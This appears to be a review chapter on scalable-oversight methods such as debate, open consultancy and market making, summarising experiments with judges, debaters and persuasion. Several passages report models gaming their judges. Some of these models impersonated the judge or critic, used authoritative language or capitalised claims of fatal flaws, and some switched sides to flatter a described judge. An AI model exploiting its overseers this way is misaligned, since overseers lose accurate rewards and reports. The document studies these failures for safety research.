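In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared assigned and open versions of both methods. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and made about five million model calls. Every question had one right answer and one wrong one.

| Type of task | Tasks | What the judge is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY stories; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA science questions with an expert's explanation | The text |
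| Closed | MMLU exam questions; GSM8KQA school mathematics; PrOntoQA logic; TruthfulQA questions that invite common falsehoods; GPQA without the explanation | Only the debaters' skill and knowledge |
| Multimodal | MMMU college questions with images | Only the debaters' skill and knowledge |

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The six procedures were the judge answering alone without the text, the judge answering alone with it (for extractive tasks), consultancy, debate, open consultancy and open debate. The main comparison used three rounds, and in debate Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech.

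When the AIs were assigned answers to defend, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all three types of task. Some judges, but not all, were also more accurate after debate than when they answered unaided.

| Judge | Debate against no help, extractive tasks | Debate against no help, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
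| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the multimodal task, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11). On the extractive tasks, every judge did best when it read the text directly.

The researchers thought GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the most informative judges for studying scalable oversight, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. With those two judges, debate gave a small benefit or none on closed tasks. Neither cutting the debate from three rounds to one nor using a single draft for each speech made a significant difference. Asking judges to write out their reasoning tended to hurt their performance or have no effect, perhaps because they then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters'.

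Kenton and colleagues also read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Of the 12 about logic puzzles, 11 were misjudged because the judge made logical errors, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. Half of the other 12, from TruthfulQA, were misjudged because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in its own favour.

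### What happened when the model's choice counted

When Gemini 1.5 Pro chose which answer to defend, as consultant or protagonist, it chose the right one on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed ones and 71% of multimodal ones. On every type of task, judges agreed with its choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate did a little worse when the choice was right but were much more likely to notice when it was wrong.

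Overall accuracy can hide this benefit, because right choices are much more common than wrong ones. On closed questions, the model chooses the right answer 84% of the time, so for each percentage point of accuracy that judges lose on right choices, they must gain more than five points on wrong ones for overall accuracy to rise. The figure is about seven points for extractive tasks and two and a half for multimodal tasks. On extractive tasks, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy. On the others, the two methods were about equal with the strongest judge, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

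Kenton and colleagues reported that open consultancy judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not, and warned that training on such verdicts could reinforce the AI's mistakes. Roger's argument breaks down when t equals f, but this result doesn't establish that they are equal, because his condition compares a true case and a false case on the same question. Gemini's right and wrong choices were on different questions, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that the ones it got wrong were harder than average. Judges were better at rejecting false answers when the consultant had been randomly assigned them than when it had chosen them.

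The accuracy figures are for the judge's answers, but Roger proposed taking the trained AI's choice as the final answer and using the judge only to provide rewards. If users had accepted Gemini's choices, they would have been right 88%, 84% and 71% of the time before any training. The judge's accuracy is evidence about the quality of the reward, which is what Kenton and colleagues wanted to know.

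### Relabelled debates

Kenton and colleagues got their open results by reusing assigned debates they had already run. They checked which answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when it answered each question directly, and marked the debater assigned that answer as the protagonist. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched its direct answer.

Open debate has almost exactly the same overall accuracy as assigned debate because the transcripts and verdicts are the same. The relabelling lets researchers sort the verdicts by whether the model's own answer was right, which helps show whether a judge would reinforce a model's mistakes. It can't show how debaters argue, or how judges react, when they know the debaters chose their side. The models also gave the answer they thought was right, not the one they thought would be most convincing.

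The first version of the results also contained an error, because the code used the judge model's direct answer instead of the stronger model's to decide which side counted as chosen. The researchers found the mistake after Roger asked about the figures. Correcting it raised weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly the consultant's own accuracy when answering directly.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that future work try a version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer. They thought this might improve judge accuracy but did not test it.

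### Later evidence on Roger's predictions

Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with proper reinforcement learning, would beat both consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories. He gave a 50% chance that the version with reasoning first would do the same on GPQA. No one appears to have published a direct test of either prediction.

Roger based the QuALITY prediction partly on the results of Khan and colleagues, whose consultants were more convincing when they defended the right answer. The gap between right and wrong answers narrowed as the consultants became more persuasive, but he expected it to grow if measured in log odds, which he considered the natural scale for a reward. If a judge is 99% confident in the true case and 98% confident in the false one, the gap is only one percentage point, but the odds are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the odds are about twice as high for the true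 case. However, the judge in that study may not have been a good guide, because it believed nearly everything the strongest consultants argued.

The experiments by Arnesen and colleagues allow a rough estimate for the same kind of story. They had the judge score a consultant for each answer separately, then combined the scores. Accuracy was 72%, compared with 77% for debate. An open consultant that could predict those scores exactly, and picked the answer with the higher score, would also be right about 72% of the time. If it could predict only the average scores, as in Roger's noisy-judge model, it might do better. However, the consultants in these experiments had trained on assigned sides.

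The 2026 experiment on mathematics by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to a training test. As a comparison for debate, they trained a model with no opponent. It reasoned privately before writing each solution, and its reward was again its share of the judge's votes. This setup is much like open consultancy, except that the model gives free-form answers instead of choosing between two options. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. After the peak, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

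The model had found ways to convince the judge that didn't depend on being right. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating one or the other in about 90% of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one version, the researchers told the model to give a wrong answer, and this bears directly on Roger's claim about deceptive AIs. The model began with much lower accuracy, but training overrode the instruction even without an opponent, and it reached a similar peak to a model without the instruction. With a weakened judge, learning to ignore the instruction took about a fifth of the training steps, and then the model started exploiting the judge instead. So the reward for being convincing did push the model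 towards the truth, as Roger predicted, for as long as solving the problem was the easiest way to convince. But t and f don't stay fixed during training. A model that discovers new ways to persuade can raise f until the truth has no advantage left. (Kenton and colleagues call the instruction a mild stress test, and an AI with its own reasons to deceive might be harder to correct.)

When the researchers showed the judge two of the model's attempts side by side and rewarded the one the judge preferred, the model exploited the judge even faster than before. Khan had argued that much of debate's benefit comes from comparison, but here neither attempt contained criticism of the other.

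Roger had also suggested a test that needs less compute and no training, in which the AI writes several arguments for each answer and submits the one the judge finds most convincing. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) describes a similar test on open-ended problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a weaker model scored them. The researchers then calculated how accuracy would change if Sonnet could submit its highest-scoring solution from a growing number of attempts.

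On programming problems, choosing from more attempts raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented that drop. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, choosing from more attempts raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, and the researchers had selected questions that the model usually got wrong or only sometimes got right.

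This method is a harsher test of a lone AI than Roger's proposal because it picks the answer after the cases are scored. It can benefit from scores that are high by chance, which an open consultant couldn't have predicted. In the noisy-judge example, writing one case for each answer and submitting the higher-scoring one would be right only 53% of the time, the same as debate.

### When the judge has good reason to trust the AI

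Someone who asks an AI a question normally sees one answer, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to consultancy. But the AI's answer isn't assigned at random, and the user may know that the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that experiments with random assignment can't show how well people oversee an AI under these conditions.

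A judge who believes everything the AI says will be right only half the time if its side is assigned at random. If the AI chooses its own answers and is right 75% of the time, she will score 75% without catching any of its mistakes. She also has good reason to keep trusting it, since it is usually right. A method that helps wary judges under random assignment may do little for her.

Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question a GPT model before giving a final answer. The researchers told them the model was right most of the time, and chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it, and the others questioned it without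 reading them first.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting its answer. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong, but they must also have rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers. Twenty of the 72 successes were lucky, because the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by questioning the model in different ways.

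People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. Their odds on it rose about threefold on average, compared with fivefold in the other group. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern with AI judges. But reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% in that group and 69% in the other.

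More time and outside sources didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each question. They first read an answer to each that GPT-4 had chosen and defended, and these answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check the answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, and neither group did better than it would have by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

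Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people helped by an AI had outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the AI for more than one turn. Some of the gain may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and trusting the AI when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

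The protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is meant to limit how much the user's trust matters. The AI still defends a single answer, but the user accepts it only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

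## Does an AI argue worse for an answer it does not believe?

Researchers who assign answers know which debater is defending a falsehood, but usually not which one is lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, define a lie as a claim the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is. On that definition, a debater that believes the wrong answer it was assigned isn't lying, and it may argue just as well as its opponent. The judge then gets no help from Irving and colleagues' central claim that lies are harder to keep up than to refute.

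It can't be rare for a debater to be assigned a correct answer it doesn't believe. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the wrong answer to 16% of the closed questions. When two copies of it debate a question it got wrong, with assigned answers, the copy defending the correct answer is probably arguing against its own opinion, while its opponent believes what it is saying.

### Measuring what the models believed

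To study belief separately from truth, Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions with no agreed right answer. A group of 250 consisted mostly of moral dilemmas, and the other 50 were contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one dilemma, a scientist realises that the military will probably use her invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it.

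The researchers tested o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model every question five times and counted its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. They also used entropy to measure how much each model's repeated answers varied. Entropy is 0 if a model always responds the same way, and about 1.10 if its responses split evenly between the two answers and a refusal. Average entropy ranged from 0.011 for Claude to 0.021 for o3.

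The models were therefore very consistent, but a model can repeat a stock answer without holding anything we would call a belief. The researchers describe their method as relatively weak.

### Choosing a side to please the judge

Before each sequential debate or consultancy, the researchers described the judge to one of the models and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote the descriptions to clash with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution would be told that the judge was vindictive and favored vigilante justice.

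When given a description of the judge, all four models frequently switched to the side that judge would favour. Without a description, they rarely abandoned their own view. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate, where they would face an opponent, while Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they would not. So the prospect of an opponent doesn't reliably stop a model from switching to the side the judge favours.

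We don't know whether the flattery worked. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and had no persona, so the debaters were appealing to a persona the judge didn't have. They were also following the researchers' instruction to win.

Even so, this is a problem for free-choice debate, open debate and open consultancy. Roger argues that an AI should choose its side because training will push it towards the most convincing answer. If the judge's prejudices are easy to guess, the most convincing answer may be the one she already believes. Two free-choice debaters who both guess her view correctly will give the same answer, and nobody will challenge it.

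Hiding the judge's identity should reduce flattery by untrained models. It may not help for long in training, because a debater can learn what a judge likes from her verdicts. Assigning the answers prevents flattery more directly, because one of the two debaters has to argue for an answer the judge doesn't like, though both can still tailor their wording to her.

### Persuasion and belief

To measure persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues had every pair of models debate every question in both formats. In the simultaneous debates, the models swapped sides, and the judge read each transcript in both orders. The researchers converted the results to chess-style Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. o3 scored 111, Claude 13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini −88.

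They then rated each model as if it were two debaters, one defending what the model believed and one defending the opposite. All four models did better when defending the side they believed. In the sequential debates, Claude rated nearly as high as o3 when both argued for their beliefs, but its overall rating was lower because it did much worse on the other side. Consultants also won more often when arguing for the side they believed, whether or not they had chosen it.

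The debaters may have won more often when defending their beliefs because the judge shared those beliefs, rather than because sincerity helped them argue. In simultaneous debates, Haiku, the judge, gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same answer, whoever was defending it. The researchers concluded that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part. If all four debaters shared Haiku's opinion on every question, each would win 84.5% of its debates when defending its belief and 15.5% when opposing it, even if it argued both sides equally well.

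Most models seem likely to agree on some of the dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. A cleaner test would use questions on which the debaters disagree, and compare how often the same answer wins when argued by a debater that believes it and by one that doesn't.

The ratings of the arguments add to the doubt. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, and was not told which side the model believed. There were three pairs per question for each model, or 1,740 comparisons per criterion. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument *against* the model's beliefs on relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It chose that argument as the less aggressive one 46.4% of the time (p = 0.0027), so it rated arguments against the model's beliefs as slightly more aggressive.

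Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A judge with opinions of its own would also explain the pattern, because a debater on the side Haiku disliked might produce more evidence and clearer arguments and still lose.

### What this means for assigned debate

Suppose belief does help, and the side a model believes wins 70% of debates between two copies of it. If the model answers 84% of questions correctly, the judge will be right 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3 ≈ 64% of the time, which is worse than asking the model directly. If the questions invite a common misconception and the model answers only 30% of them correctly, the judge will be right 42% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

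When one side's advantage comes only from the model believing its answer, the verdict therefore tends to follow the model's opinion and can't correct its mistakes. To correct them, the judge has to respond to something that favours the truth even when the debaters don't believe it, such as a quotation she can check.

Training might also remove the advantage. Carro and colleagues didn't train their debaters, and they note that people find deception easier with practice. A debater rewarded for winning on both sides would get a lot of practice. But when Khan and colleagues selected for persuasiveness, their debaters gained more from being assigned the truth, although those debaters had a text to quote.

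An AI arguing unopposed may be nearly as persuasive when its answer is false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned language models answers to questions about science, logic and probability, and had them try to persuade people. In one experiment, participants first had four conversations in which the model was right. In the fifth, it moved their confidence towards its answer by about 45 points on average, and by about 46 points when that answer was false. Across the four experiments, the models were more persuasive when right only with people who were already very confident. However, the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, and nobody argued against the models.

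### The advantage of speaking second

In a sequential debate, the second speaker in each round has read its opponent's latest argument, and nobody can answer its final speech. In Kovařík and Carey's theory, a large advantage for the last speaker is a warning sign. Carro and colleagues looked for one in 290 sequential debates between each pair of models. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would win 163 or more only about 2% of the time. The second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairs, all except o3 against Gemini.

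Speaking order may not explain all of this. The first speaker chose its side after reading the description of the judge, and the second speaker had to take the other side. The models then swapped places and debated again. The researchers argue that the swap rules out any effect of who defended which side, but that is true only if the two models choose different sides. If both choose the side the described judge would like, the second speaker defends the opposite side both times, and Haiku may well have preferred that side.

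Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found the reverse with human judges. Their 369 participants each read a debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, so the first speaker won about six times in ten either way. Order mattered at least as much as the rhetorical tricks the researchers were testing, such as jargon and padding, which moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the same result could arise if the two stories in which the real culprit's accuser spoke first were easier to solve.

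The effect of speaking order is difficult to isolate because changing who speaks first also changes what everyone says afterwards, as *When Order Matters* (2026) explains. Simultaneous turns avoid this problem, which is why Carro and colleagues used them in their 2026 experiments.

### Debaters that abandon their side

Sometimes a model stops defending its assigned answer. In *Arguing for the Truth*, Mester had two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, debate 50 factual questions. In mathematics and physics, where Mester told them to act as experts, debaters sometimes changed their answers halfway through or proposed one that wasn't among the options. Some of those defending a wrong answer admitted it was wrong and suggested working out the right one together. Claude gave this reason in a note to the human evaluator: "as a mathematician, I must acknowledge when a mathematical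 argument is definitively incorrect."

Such honesty is welcome in an assistant, but it undermines the experiment. A judge can easily pick the right answer when a debater admits that its assigned answer is wrong, so her accuracy is weak evidence of how she would do against a model that is willing to lie. This is one reason why researchers forbid debaters to concede.

Newer models abandon their roles too. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read political statements charitably and gave it a fact-check of each one. Claude also scored the statements for factual quality. It kept to its role in all 44 cases where it gave a positive score, 18 of the 35 where it gave a neutral one, and none of the 71 where it judged the statement to be distorted. Models can also abandon a critical role. Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned to criticise the claim that rent control makes housing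 less affordable for new tenants, which mainstream economists largely accept, but it supported the claim in two of five attempts.

Mistral Large kept to the charitable role 67% of the time and Claude 39%. When Mistral Large failed, it tended to become neutral rather than hostile. However, Mistral Large also classified the texts, including its own. Dietrich's prompts also gave the fact-check priority over the role, so Claude may have left the role to follow that instruction.

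Some models don't play an assigned opponent at all. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents debate a draft constitution, and one of them plays an adversary called the Hegemon. In two of the six model families tested, the Hegemon agreed with the other agents from the start.

A half-hearted argument isn't always a sign of disbelief, though. *Stance Drift* (2026) describes models that fail to preserve a position they have to convey, and suggests mundane causes, such as losing track of negations or mistaking a cautious argument in favour of a claim for an argument against it.

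In a study described by Kish (2022) in *Polarized Speech*, competitive debaters who were randomly assigned a side came to think it was the better one, even when it contradicted their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues measured their models' beliefs only before the debates, so we can't tell whether arguing for a side had a similar effect on the models.

### Debating only real disagreements

A designer can avoid the problem by having models defend only answers they believe. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had four small vision-language models answer questions about images. When two models disagreed, each defended its own answer before a judge that couldn't see the image.

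| Model | Its own accuracy on disputed questions | Judge's accuracy after debate | Judge's accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 60.5% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 59.3% | 46.5% |

The weaker models gained a lot partly because their opponents were right more often, so Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model, is a better test. Debate improved on that model's own answers by 5.5 percentage points, but on consultancy by only 0.6.

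Neither debater has to lie in this design, so the judge can't count on lies being hard to defend. She has to work out which of two sincere debaters is mistaken. As with free choice, if both models make the same mistake, they give the same answer and there is no debate.

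## Can one system give the answer while others argue about it?

Another system can supply the answers that debaters argue about. In 2019, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers do safety research together, identified three uses for this arrangement.

In the first use, someone checks an existing answer, which may be her own best guess or come from an AI she doesn't trust. One debater argues that the answer is right and another that it is wrong. Alternatively, she can collect rival answers, hold a debate between the original and each rival, and reject the original if it loses any of them. That rule is harsh if she is a fallible judge. If she wrongly rejects a right answer in 10% of debates and her mistakes are independent, a right answer survives ten debates only 35% of the time. Stuart Armstrong's idea for a "devil's advocate" AI is an example of this first use.

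The second use is training. A system proposes answers to many questions, debaters argue over them, and the verdicts determine which answers training reinforces. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, works in a similar way. Its neural network suggests promising moves, a search explores what would follow, and training pushes the network towards the moves the search ranked highest. The network acts as the answerer, the search as the debate, and the rules of Go as the judge. Irving and colleagues thought this similarity was a reason to be confident that debate could produce superhuman performance. But a person judging an argument can be fooled, which can't happen when the rules of Go determine the winner.

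In the third use, a person wants a good answer to one question. She asks two capable AIs and promises a reward to the one whose answer wins a debate. The AIs know this before they answer, so both have a reason to give an answer that would win. She may therefore be able to use either answer without waiting for the verdict. The team knew of no existing example of this use.

| Use | Who answers | Who argues | Who earns the reward |
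|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | Anyone, including a person or an untrusted AI | Two debaters, for and against the answer or for it and a rival | The winning debater |
| Training an answerer | The system in training | Two debaters, possibly copies of that system | The winning debater, and the answerer if its answer wins |
| Rewarding a good answer | Two AIs, with one answer each | The same two AIs or two others | The AI whose answer wins, and its debater if it has a separate one |

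### Debating a handwritten digit

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on AI debate, using images instead of language. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, using only a few pixels. The judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time when it saw four randomly chosen lit pixels, and 59.4% of the time when it saw six.

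Two debaters could see the whole image. The honest one named the true digit and the liar named a false one. They then took turns revealing lit pixels to the judge until it had seen four or six. Neither could fake a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge scored higher.

The untrained debaters chose each move using a tree search, which ran 10,000 simulations of how the game might continue and used the judge to score the results. The liar had nine attempts at each image, one for each false digit, and the researchers counted the image as a win for the liar if any attempt worked.

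The honest debater still won on 85.2% of images when the judge saw four pixels and 88.9% when it saw six. We can compare these figures with the judge's accuracy on random pixels, because the true digit had to beat all nine alternatives.

Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues blamed the rule that debaters could reveal only lit pixels. Without that rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

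### Why the liar has to name its digit first

In another version of the game, the liar didn't have to name a digit beforehand. It won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest win rate when the liar names no digit | Honest win rate when the liar names one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

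Suppose the image shows a 4. A liar that hasn't named a digit can start with pixels that fit a 9, then switch to pixels that fit a 7 if the honest debater rules out 9. The honest debater has to guard against every false digit with only two or three pixels. If the liar has to name its digit at the start and picks 9, the honest debater can use all its pixels to rule out 9.

Naming a digit in advance also made the order of play matter much less. With four pixels and no named lie, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it went first and 68.4% when it went second. With a named lie, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

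Committing to an answer early can backfire if the opponent is free to name the true answer too. In a later version of the experiment, one agent named a digit, and its opponent then named one before either revealed any of the image. If the first digit was strong enough, the opponent's best move was to name it too. Neither side had any reason to reveal useful parts of the image after that. A judge that saw only the parts they revealed was right about 58% of the time, roughly what it would have managed with randomly chosen parts. When the opponent named its digit only after all the parts had been revealed, the judge was right 81% to 88% of the time, depending on the number of turns.

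### Training a classifier without labels

The AI Safety Camp team repeated the original experiment and got similar results. The honest debater won more often when the debaters could reveal more pixels or search further ahead. With weak search, the second player had a large advantage, which mostly disappeared as the search improved. The team suspected that playing second was easier for weak searchers because there were fewer moves left to search.

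They also tried Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The honest debater did somewhat worse, probably because these images have more lit pixels, so the search had roughly ten times as many possible moves per turn. The team had limited computing power and tested the strongest digit debaters on only 100 images.

The team then used debates to train a new network to recognise digits.

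1. The network sees a whole image and proposes a label.
2. Tree-search debaters argue about the label before a judge that sees six pixels. The opponent doesn't have to name a rival label.
3. If the proposed label wins, training pushes the network towards it. If it loses, the network stays as it was.

The network was never given the true labels. Training was stable, and the network's accuracy rose significantly above the honest debater's win rate in the same debates. The team thought this was probably because some of the judge's errors cancelled out.

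A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose a network starts by guessing equally among the ten digits for a group of similar images. The true label wins 70% of its debates, and each false one wins 20%. After each round, the network learns to give labels in proportion to the number of debates each one won, so the true label's odds against any one false label grow 3.5 times larger each round. After four rounds, the network gives the true label about 94% of the time, even though that label still loses 30% of its debates.

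Consistent errors don't cancel out. If the label 8 wins debates more often than the label 5 for some images of 5s, the network learns to call those images 8s.

The debaters were also weak, running only 100 simulations per move. The team estimated that training on their debates gave about the same result as training on debates with randomly chosen pixels. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn from noisy verdicts, but it provides little evidence about whether good arguments help. The honest debater's win rate is also different from the truth-promotion likelihood, which the team left to future work because measuring it takes more computing power.

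The later version of the experiment, which revealed four of an image's 36 sections, added a comparison with a lone agent. The judge had been trained on random sections, and the harder the lone agent searched, the worse its labels became, because it found rare combinations of sections that fooled the judge. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. When an opponent chose half the sections, accuracy stayed within about four points of its starting level.

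However, averaging the judge's opinion over random sections, without any search, worked almost as well. Debate never beat this average by more than 2.9 points. When the researchers trained judges on the kind of evidence each method produced, debate had no meaningful advantage over a lone agent. In these image games, the opponent mostly seems to stop the answerer from exploiting a judge that hasn't been trained on such evidence. It doesn't seem to help judges with that training reach better answers.

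### An answerer that predicts the judge

A debater that also chooses the answer has a reason to leave out useful facts. In the holiday debate, Bob has no reason to mention the traveller's passport when he recommends Bali, because Alice would use it against him. But a traveller who picks Bali needs to know to order an expedited passport. Under one proposal, one system would suggest options by predicting what the person would choose, and a separate system would be rewarded for helping her think about them. But if she rates how helpful the second system was, it may learn to make her feel enlightened without improving her judgement.

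Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) also gives the answering to a predictor. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure has four steps.

1. The predictor estimates how likely the judge will think "yes" is after she has heard all the arguments.
2. An adversary sees the estimate and writes an argument meant to move the judge as far from it as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the estimates settle or the adversary reaches a limit on the number of arguments.
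4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives her own probability.

The predictor scores higher the closer each of its estimates is to the judge's final probability, and the adversary scores higher the further its argument moves the predictor's next estimate. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

Suppose the question is whether to go to Bali, and the predictor starts at 70%. The adversary says the passport won't arrive in time, and the estimate falls to 20%. The adversary then argues the other way, mentioning the expedited service, and the estimate rises to 75%, which matches the judge's final estimate. With practice, the predictor can learn to anticipate both arguments and give 75% at the start.

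The name "market making" comes from financial markets, where a market maker quotes prices and traders profit when prices move their way. If no argument can move the predictor's estimate, that estimate should already account for every available argument. Hubinger thought this could make market making more complete than debate, which considers only the best arguments for two positions. But the predictor estimates what the judge will believe, and he acknowledged that it will learn to give false answers if false arguments convince the judge more than true ones.

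The adversary also has to be myopic, meaning it cares only about the reward for its current argument. Otherwise it might release information in small pieces to earn more overall. Hubinger hoped developers could check for myopia more easily than they could check whether a debater was planning across several debates.

One reader objected that market making would handle long calculations badly. When a judge who can add only two numbers wants the sum of a long list, debaters can use subtotals to narrow their dispute. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's subtotals, so the adversary has to take her through the whole list.

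Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers for the two halves of the list. If the predictor first learns to add short lists correctly, it can build up to longer ones. The reader answered that many questions don't divide into simpler ones, and the citations may then be circular. The predictor's claim that 8 − 5 = 2 could support its claim that 2 + 5 = 8, which supports the first.

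The same reader doubted that the adversary would always want the predictor to learn the truth. For example, someone might flip far more coins than the adversary has time to reveal, and ask how many landed heads. The judge counts the heads she has seen and assumes half of the rest are heads. An adversary that reveals one random coin at a time moves her estimate by half a coin each time, so it keeps earning rewards. If it taught the predictor to give the right total immediately, it would earn nothing. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic adversary wouldn't consider how its habits affect the predictor's earlier estimates. The reader doubted that the proposed training would produce such an adversary.

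*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version by prompting language models. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another copy tried to persuade the first to change its answer. The exchange stopped after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers compared the final answer with the first.

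On average, Qwen3 models improved by 6 to 10 percentage points on each of five sets of questions about facts, ethics and common sense. GPT models improved by less than 3 points on four sets and got slightly worse on the fifth. The largest open-weight GPT model gained half a point on one set and lost accuracy on the other four.

This was mainly a test of whether a model can improve its own answers. The model that gave the answers also decided how to respond to the arguments, so there was no separate, weaker judge to predict. The comparison with the first copy's initial answer can't rule out that simply asking it to reconsider several times might also have helped. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies took part in good faith.

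Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* describes a simpler alternative called distilled debate. A model predicts who would win a debate on the question, and the developer uses the predicted winner's answer without holding the debate. Like an open consultant, the predictor ignores random variation in individual verdicts, but it also benefits from debaters exposing each other's mistakes.

Unlike an open consultant, though, the predictor can't show the judge the reasoning that led to its answer. People also can't learn from a debate why it chose that answer.

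### What a separate answerer can get away with

An answerer trained on debate verdicts learns to give answers that the debaters can't defeat, including wrong answers with flaws they can't find. If the debaters catch 19 out of 20 kinds of mistake, training can still reward the answerer for making the remaining kind. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the answerer, but if a developer uses debaters of fixed strength, the answerer may become more capable than they are.

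The later image experiment slightly supports this worry. When the researchers gave the opponent more search power in two-turn games, the first agent chose the true label slightly more often on all six sets of images.

In their 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained an answerer, Alice, together with a critic, Bob, but planned to deploy only Alice's first response. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as he can whether or not his client is guilty. They are willing to let Bob lie if this improves Alice's answers.

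But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. He wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early experiments, this made Alice's accuracy collapse. So Bob can ruin Alice's answers by corrupting the reward she learns from, even if a developer discards everything he writes. The researchers had to limit how much Bob could write to the judge, though not how much he could reason privately. They worried that the limit might also stop him from explaining real but subtle flaws.

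### When debaters have a reason to cooperate

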